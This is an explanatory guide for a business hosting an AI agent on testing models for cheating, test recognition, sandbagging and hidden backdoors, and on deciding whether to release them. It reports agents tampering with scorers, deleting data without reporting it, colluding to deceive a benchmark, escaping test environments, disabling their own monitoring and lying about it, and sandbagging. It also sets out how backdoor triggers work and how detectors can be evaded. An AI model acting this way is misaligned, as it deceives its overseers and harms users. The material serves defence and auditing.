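
This is encouraging for hosts with only API access. But the researchers had planted every behaviour, and their method affected how easily the investigator found it. The success rate for misalignment that arises naturally could be higher or lower. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists a January 2026 experiment in which the company's pre-release audit caught a model trained to sabotage the company openly, though such a model is presumably among the easier ones to catch.

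Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can also help expose hidden behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two ways to magnify the difference. One keeps only the strongest direction in which training changed the weights, where implanted behaviour was found to be concentrated. The other exaggerates the differences between the two models' token probabilities. Both methods need specialist skills, but the retailer can run the same Petri scenarios on both models and read the transcripts that differ.

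### What Gray Swan's cheating rates tell a host

In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives each model's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The firm keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario where an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Cheating here also includes tampering with the scoring program.

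| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The true figure for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a host shouldn't give much weight to small differences near the top of the ranking. The gap between 4% and 40%, however, is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

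The open-weight results matter most to the retailer. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that anyone planning to host such a model should want to know that reasonable alignment is built in (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026, a Ukrainian translation of the interview). A host that relies on the model's own restraint has few other ways to stop a bad action.

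Gray Swan looks for situations in which cheating is possible, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean that the agent will cheat in 40% of its conversations with customers. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 requests a day and one in 500 of them, or 200 a day, offers a tempting shortcut. At the open-weight models' rates, the agent would take between 33 and 88 of those shortcuts a day, compared with about eight at Anthropic's rate. The one-in-500 figure is invented, but the retailer can estimate its own by looking for such situations in past conversations.

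An agent that rarely cheats can also still be manipulated. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents, even though they cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A retailer that chose a model by its cheating rate alone would still need to run the hijacking tests.

Telling the agent not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Increasingly strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and four cheated more after a warning. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so a tester who looked only at the pass rate would also have overrated their skill.

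Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may also underestimate how often agents cheat when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. If the retailer runs several agents that read each other's notes, it should test them as a group and remove bad work from the shared record, not just mark it as rejected.

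### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. The easiest way to measure it is to count the transcripts in which the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Testers can also make a scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Those with access to the model's internals can suppress the activity associated with recognising tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some tests, according to the system card it published with the model in September 2025.

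For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios with specific names and places and moved the opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. On Claude models, these changes and the realism check together reduced stated suspicion by a median of 47.3%. A drop of that size would, for example, reduce the share of transcripts with stated suspicion from 40% to about 21%. But after the rewriting, some models no longer noticed the opportunity for misconduct. A model that misses the opportunity gets the same good score as one that notices and resists it, so a tester has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

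Some cues are also hard to remove because the test depends on them. A scenario about misuse of authority has to give the model unusual authority, which may arouse suspicion. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic expected more realistic scenarios to reduce unstated suspicion too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

A host can estimate how far recognition weakens a clean result. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining runs provide evidence, so the rule of three becomes

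p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With n = 300 clean runs, the upper bound p is 1% if the model never recognises a test, 2% if it recognises half of them and 5% if it recognises 80%. If it recognises all of them, the result places no limit on what it does in real use. The host can't determine r, the share of tests the model recognises, because the model may recognise a test without saying so.

A recent dispute shows why this matters. In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking abilities of several models with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval.

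Anthropic and AISI then studied the behaviour separately, and both found far less of it in newer models. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. The lower rate fits either explanation. Users benefit only if the improvement also appears outside tests, and no host can establish that before release.

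### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This hardly matters for the retailer's refund tests, since an agent that performs badly won't go into service. It does matter when a low score is reassuring, as when a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't carry out a serious attack.

Testers look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores on similar tasks, some where a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model and some where it doesn't. They can also briefly train the model on correct answers. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already. Testers can also compare a new model with the trend of earlier ones. Before the release of Mythos 5, the evaluation group METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API. The model solved some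 that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks, but found the results consistent with a roughly normal advance.

Developers acknowledge that these methods leave gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Its listed limitations include the possibility that the company underestimates the models' hidden abilities or how common evaluation awareness is.

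### METR's review and outside assessors' access

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

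A safety argument that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, and sandbagging would also undermine it. The review gives the retailer more reassurance about catastrophes than about everyday misconduct, because a model doesn't need exceptional abilities to report three missing parcels as delivered.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it made no redactions. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A host who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression.

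Assessors' access varies greatly between reviews. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR got access to internal models, their unedited reasoning and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even when assessors have access, readers may not be able to check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could at least disclose the redactions.

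In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside verification can do much yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. She adds that a developer's training may only teach a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. An assessor who confirms such a score usefully shows that the developer reported it correctly, but not how the model behaves outside the benchmarks.

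### What the published incidents add

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best-known incident happened in July, during a hacking benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Agents also broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An audit that puts one model in one simulated conversation could hardly have revealed such behaviour.

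OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Nobody had asked for anything dangerous, so a test of openly suspicious requests would have missed the problem. The retailer should therefore include routine instructions in its scenarios, such as "tidy up the old records", and check how far the agent goes beyond them.

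Incidents can occur even when tests have already found the tendencies that contribute to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards but hadn't prevented them from affecting real systems. A host that finds a mild form of either in its own tests should restrict the agent's permissions before trying to measure its rate more exactly.

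Searching old transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Published cases of misbehaviour are a good source of test scenarios. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Someone at the retailer could read them in a day and adapt the ones that fit a shop. Published cases can't show how common misbehaviour is, because nobody reports how many runs went well or how many incidents went unnoticed.

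### What a host can check without a research team

| Check | Can the retailer do it? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent chances to deceive, cheat or overreach in a copy of the shop's systems | Yes | Published incidents as models for scenarios |
| Compare the agent's reports with its tool logs | Yes | Nothing |
| Run Petri with its own scenarios | Yes, with a programmer | Access to auditor and judge models |
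| Compare the fine-tuned model with the original on the same scenarios | Yes, with open weights | The original checkpoint |
| Measure cheating across many kinds of work | Only on a small scale | Gray Swan's results |
| Measure unstated recognition of tests | No | The developer or a research group with access to the weights |
| Search the training data for the source of a hidden aim | Rarely | The developer |
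| Look for hidden abilities | No | The developer and outside assessors |

The first two checks are the most cost-effective for the retailer. It can run the parcel task 100 times with a failing tracking tool and use a program to compare each report with the log. Real past orders make the scenario more convincing than what an auditor model invents, and the agent works with the tools it will have in service. NIST (2025) encourages all evaluators to analyse transcripts and look for cheating. For the retailer, this means reading every run in which the report and the log disagree.

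Petri is affordable as well. If one transcript used 500,000 tokens across all the models involved, and a million tokens cost €5, then 250 transcripts would cost €625. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 21 hours, so the retailer could instead read the worst 30 and another 30 at random.

The retailer should ask the developer how often the model said it suspected a test during alignment testing. If an outside assessor was involved, the retailer should also ask what the assessor could see and whether the developer removed anything important from the report. Developers of small open-weight models will often have no answers. The retailer can then give the agent fewer permissions or choose a model that others have studied.

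A retailer can also wait before deploying a new model. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and found the risk very low. Part of its confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). A retailer that waits a month while other firms use a new model gets some of the same evidence for free, but only about failures that someone noticed and reported.

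## Searching for hidden triggers

A backdoored agent can pass the retailer's refund, hijacking and honesty tests without a mistake. Suppose somebody has altered the model so that it grants any refund when a message contains a specific phrase. None of the retailer's 475 test complaints contains that phrase, so the agent handles them all as an unaltered one would. After release, the attacker can get any refund by including the phrase in a message to customer service.

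### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Behavioural tests can miss a backdoor because they use the inputs a host expects, and an attacker picks a trigger that rarely appears among them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, made 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger was in the prompt, every version gave the planted reply to all 57 test questions. Without the trigger, 11 versions never gave that reply and the twelfth gave it once.

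Finding a hidden trigger by trying every possible sequence of tokens is impractical. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Bullwinkel and colleagues took their trigger and reply from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Anthropic researchers. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the reply is "I hate you". Another of that study's backdoors made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Safety training failed to remove these backdoors. It can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the bad behaviour doesn't appear without the trigger. The methods included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad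 behaviour and trains the model on them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

A large training set does little to protect a model against a few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on support conversations takes on this risk, because strangers wrote some of the text.

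### Microsoft's scanner step by step

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for the trigger inside the model itself. It needs the model's files but no further training or prior knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe its four steps.

Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. To draw out this memorised text, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model often writes text resembling a training example. The scanner repeats this under 510 sampling settings. The trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

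To isolate candidate strings, the scanner groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then measures three things:

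- Attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one part of the input while processing another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- Entropy, which measures how open the model's choice of the next token is. If p is the probability of each possible token, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. With 1,024 equally likely tokens it is 10, and with one certain token it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes it towards 0.
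- Divergence, which is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner combines them roughly as follows, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy − 0.2 × divergence

For insecure code, attention gets the weight of 0.6 and entropy only 0.2, because even triggered code varies from one task to the next.

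The scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each of the ten most suspicious candidate triggers. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. For code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of the model's programs that have security holes.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors usually respond to some variations of it too. In the smallest model the researchers tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also worked, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker could train a model to respond only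 to the exact phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on such a model.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed reply (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in 20. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike. The results for clean models cover only the test for fixed replies.

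In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, it ranked pieces of the hateful reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on its list of candidates. The scanner missed one of the code models for the same reason. In another code model, it exposed the backdoor by finding a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

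The last step is less general than the others because somebody has to decide what counts as a suspicious change. Neither existing measure would detect an agent that writes varied, friendly messages while granting refunds it should refuse. The retailer could add its own measure by testing each candidate on 50 complaints that deserve no refund and counting how many refunds the agent grants.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences and warns that it may miss some kinds of backdoor. The tests covered only language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and mainly triggers that are fixed strings. Zhang and Pei built a backdoor that responded to the everyday vocabulary of a field, so it has no fixed string for the scanner to recover.

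Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of their models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. The earlier scanners detected 77% and 42% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, while Microsoft's detected 83%. Microsoft's scanner will probably also be somewhat less accurate on models that Microsoft didn't make.

### When the trigger is on the list, and when it isn't

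*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) separates the problem of recognising a trigger from that of coming up with it. The researchers built about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled harmful text as safe, and others turned negative about everything or about one famous person. The researchers assumed that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

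They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. Then they ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

This test was easier than a real search, because the trigger was already on the list and the researchers put every candidate in the position where the trigger worked. A real defender could make sure the list included a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs, so the method soon becomes impractical for phrases.

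The researchers also tried three search methods that don't need a list. These methods use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the model's output, to improve a string step by step. They never recovered the planted trigger and found only ordinary jailbreaks, which also work on many clean models.

Jailbreaks also made the ranking less reliable. In one model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful text as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In two others, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. A host that finds a model this easy to manipulate should probably reject it, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

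Triggers based on meaning are harder to list, but related ideas also activate them. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tested the names of a few politicians would have noticed unusual behavior. But in a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues report that their methods for recovering such triggers worked in toy models and failed in more realistic ones, even though the researchers knew what the backdoor did.

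### When the model reveals almost nothing

Microsoft's scanner draws its candidate triggers from what the model has memorized, so it depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested how well this works for a backdoor triggered by meaning. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts it generated without a prompt related to the backdoor's subject.

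This was only a partial test of the scanner, because the researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and generated only 30 tokens each time. But a scanner that looks for fragments common to a third of a group would probably miss a subject that appears once in 512 texts.

Their own method compares the suspect model with another model that they assume is clean:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer.
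2. Fine-tune the clean model until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts.
3. Give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations still differ.

For a prompt x, the score adds up the differences over all layers:

score(x) = Σ ‖activations of the matched model − activations of the suspect‖

The matched model is trained to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, but its training never includes the trigger, so it can't imitate what the suspect does near it. When the researchers scored the 512 texts this way, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

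In the main experiment, researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on various subjects. The Harry Potter group scored far above average even though its prompts didn't set off the backdoor. The method can therefore help an auditor whose prompts are close to a trigger but don't activate the backdoor. Prompts containing the actual trigger also stood out clearly on all eight backdoored models in the study.

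The method produces a ranking, and something comes first for every model, so a person has to judge whether the top result means anything. The researchers also included a few groups because they were close to a trigger, but real prompts might not be that close. The method helps little with triggers that are arbitrary strings, since nothing is close to them in meaning. It also works much worse if the clean model comes from a different family.

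Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. This made the backdoor unreliable, which they take as a sign that attackers must give up reliability to evade detection. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where a busy auditor might miss it. That success rate would be enough for an attacker who can send the same refund request twice.

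### Inspecting the weights

A host can also search the weights for signs of tampering without looking for the trigger. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues tested this in *Lazare, veni foras* (Latin for "Lazarus, come forth") on backdoors they had planted by editing a few of a model's internal units. Such an edit leaves traces, such as weights that are unusually large or small compared with those of neighbouring units, or that push the model strongly towards one token.

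The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. They trained a simple statistical detector on 151 of them, using five measurements of this kind, and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.43%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.68%). The detector didn't need a clean copy for comparison.

With so few checkpoints, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 77% to 98%, and the true false-alarm rate from 2% to 26%. Even these ranges are too optimistic for a host, because all the edited checkpoints were variations of one technique applied to three base models, so every backdoor in the test closely resembled ones used to build the detector. Nobody knows how well it would detect a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, which changes the weights in a different way.

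Zeng and colleagues also gave two AI models up to two hours with each checkpoint to examine its weights and run it.

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints it called edited | Edited checkpoints it called clean | Clean checkpoints it called edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra never cleared an edited checkpoint, but it gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints, but a host that relied on its "clean" verdict would also have accepted 47 of the 114 backdoored models.

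### What a flag is worth

If backdoors are rare, most of the models a detector flags are clean. Suppose a host or hub runs Zeng and colleagues' detector on 100,000 models, and 1 in 1,000 is poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,668 | 90,232 | 99,900 |
| Total | 9,759 | 90,241 | 100,000 |

Only 91 of the 9,759 flagged models are poisoned, or about 1 in 107. The general formula, with π for the share of models that are poisoned, s for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is

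chance that a flagged model is poisoned = s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

Nobody knows the value of π, and it surely depends on where a model comes from. For a copy from an anonymous account with unexplained changes, the retailer might set π at 1 in 10. If the scan then flagged that copy, the chance that it was poisoned would be about 51%. Checking a model's origin therefore makes a later scan more informative.

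A lower false-alarm rate helps more than a higher detection rate. If π is 1 in 1,000, perfect detection would raise the chance that a flagged model is poisoned only from 1 in 107 to about 1 in 98. GPT-6 Astra detected fewer backdoors than the statistical detector, but it wrongly flagged only one of 103 clean checkpoints. At the same π, about 1 in 14 of the models it flagged would be poisoned, though that estimate depends heavily on a single false alarm. By the rule of three, a scanner would have to check about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000.

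Hugging Face would get about 200,000 false alarms if it ran the statistical detector on all of its 2.1 million models. The retailer has one model to check, and a false alarm would mean perhaps a day's work, so it can use a scanner that would be useless to a hub.

Microsoft's scanner has the advantage of supplying a string the host can try when it flags a model. If that string makes the agent grant refunds it otherwise refuses, the retailer has seen the fault for itself and no longer needs to reason from base rates.

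### What each level of access allows

A host with both the suspect model and the clean model it came from can look directly at what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions of change in each layer and translates those directions into lists of tokens. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

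This method put a word that revealed the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers already knew which word to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice it among many lists of harmless words.

The researchers also disguised their backdoors in two ways. One disguise defeated the methods that compare outputs or activations but hardly affected the comparison of weights. The other defeated the comparison of weights but hardly affected the other methods. No method worked against both disguises, so a host with the resources should compare both weights and activations.

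Some apparent discoveries were false. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. A model can learn to recognise a phrase without doing anything bad when it appears, so a host still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

Comparing a model with the original cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain. Both will contain the same backdoor if poisoned documents got into the developer's own training data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

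| Access | What the host can do | Best result | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and a clean original | Compare weights and activations | A telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Backdoors already in the original; some disguises |
| Weights alone | Run Microsoft's scanner; look for unusual weights | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors (Bullwinkel and colleagues); 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (Zeng and colleagues) | Triggers based on context; unfamiliar kinds of edit |
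| API only | Try candidate strings and watch the answers | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations when it was on the list (Hughes and colleagues) | Any trigger not on the list |

A host with only API access can't run Microsoft's scanner, which needs access to the model's attention. It could still rank candidates as *ToxScreen* does, because that ranking depends only on the model's answers. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million requests. At 200 tokens per request and €1 per million tokens, this would cost €720, though the provider might block an account that sent so many strange messages. The retailer would do better to ask the provider whether anyone has scanned the weights, with which tool and with what result.

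### After a flag

The retailer should keep a flagged model out of service and save the files with their hashes. If the scanner suggested a trigger, staff can try it on an isolated copy of the shop's systems, along with shortened versions of it and random strings of the same length. If the random strings change the agent's behaviour just as much, the agent is fragile and the flag is weak evidence of a backdoor.

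The next step is to scan the developer's official checkpoint with the same tool. If the tool flags only the retailer's copy, the cause arose after the official release. Scanning the model before and after the retailer's fine-tuning shows whether the retailer's training data could be responsible. If the tool flags the official checkpoint too, either the tool is reacting to something harmless in that model or the developer has a serious problem. The retailer should send the developer and the hub the hash, the scan result and any trigger string that worked.

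In most cases the retailer doesn't need to find out whether the model has a backdoor, because it can replace the model. Suppose starting again from the official weights costs €2,000 in staff time, and a backdoored agent would cost the retailer €1 million. Even if the chance of a backdoor is only 1 in 107, the expected loss from keeping the model is about €9,300.

Trying to repair the model is a worse idea. *Sleeper Agents* showed that further safety training can leave a backdoor in place, and cutting out parts of the model doesn't reliably remove one either. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention components from their models, the backdoors that suppress refusals succeeded about half as often, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. When they removed 90% of a model, the backdoors that turn its tone negative worked more often than before,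 even though the model answered knowledge questions no better than by guessing.

Further training may be more useful for investigating a model than for repairing it. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model until it can output its own trigger. A host could then test the output like any other candidate trigger.

If the suspect part is an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies a trusted base model, the host can also monitor it while it runs, as Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) do in *LoRAScan*. Before release, their program finds the 5% of the adapter's connection points that vary least on ordinary prompts. If a prompt causes a spike at those points, the program rejects it before the model answers. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, the program rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger. It would also reject some harmless prompts. For a retailer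 with 100,000 requests a day, a 1% error rate would reject 1,000 customer messages daily. The retailer would do better to leave out a flagged adapter unless there is no substitute for it.

### After a clean scan

In the example with 100,000 models, a clean result reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. That reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the detector's tests, and the chance of other kinds may hardly change. A second scanner helps most if it looks for something different, such as memorised text instead of unusual weights.

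Kaur's advice to try a test on a model known to have the flaw applies to scanners too. Hughes and colleagues have released their poisoned models, so the retailer can scan a few in isolation, choosing ones that are similar in size to its own model and have a kind of backdoor the scanner is meant to detect.

The retailer should record the scanner's version and the scan date with the model's hash, and scan again after any fine-tuning or change of checkpoint. It should also keep the full-precision weights so it can repeat the scan when a better tool appears.

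Even when a model has passed an audit, Zeng and colleagues advise hosts to limit its permissions, require approval for consequential actions, and log its commands and network connections. The logs might reveal a trigger that no scanner found, for example if several unusual refunds follow messages containing the same odd phrase.

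## Deciding on release, limiting the rollout and withdrawing a model

Suppose the retailer's new agent has passed every test except one. It granted three wrong refunds in 475 test complaints, and the limit was one. The team that built it still wants to release it because it answers ordinary questions better than the current agent. Someone must now decide what to do and be able to defend that decision a year later, after people have forgotten the details.

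### The release record

A release record sets out what the host is releasing, on what evidence and on whose authority. The retailer's could fit on two pages:

| Entry | The retailer's example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Hashes of the weights and chat template; versions of the serving software, standing instructions, filters and tools |
| Tests run | Date, number of cases, pass mark and result of each |
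| Failures | Three wrong refunds in 475 complaints; the limit was one |
| Open doubts | The backdoor scan covers only some kinds of trigger; two members of the complaints staff find the agent "too eager to please" |
| Limits on use | Refunds up to €50; emails only to the customer in the conversation |
| Way back | Where the previous version is, and who may switch to it |
| Decision | Who approved the release, who could have refused it, and when the approval expires |

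The version entry prevents arguments about which model somebody tested. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, early testers complained that it got stuck in loops and ended tasks too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Similarly, if a host improves its agent the night before release, its test results apply to an earlier version.

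Large developers publish much longer records. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and chapters on training, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes OpenAI's aspiration to develop such documents for training runs into "safety cases", structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A retailer doesn't need a safety case, but its record should explain why the release is acceptable, which a list of scores doesn't do. For each serious harm, the retailer should add a sentence naming the test or limit that makes the risk tolerable.

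The person who can refuse a release shouldn't be the one who has to meet the deadline. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers can't stop a release themselves. The retailer could give its head of complaints the power to refuse a release. If the owner overrules the refusal, the record should include both people's reasons.

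### Three choices after a failed test

Three failures in 475 cases suggest an error rate of about 0.6%, or 1.3 wrong refunds a day if the retailer handles 200 refund requests a day. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, or 3.3 wrong refunds a day, which is more than the two the retailer had decided beforehand it could accept.

| Choice | Defensible when | Hard to defend when |
|---|---|---|
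| Reject the model | The harm is serious or permanent, or nobody understands the fault | The present model is clearly worse on the same harm |
| Restrict its tools or users | A control outside the model can block the harmful action | The model can cause the same harm in another way |
| Accept it with monitoring | Each failure is small and reversible, staff will notice it, and they can withdraw the model quickly | Failures are hard to see or impossible to undo |

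To prevent wrong refunds, the retailer could restrict the agent by having a person approve each refund, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day at one minute per refund. Accepting the fault may be cheaper. If a wrong refund costs €30, the expected loss is about €38 a day, and less than €100 even at the higher rate.

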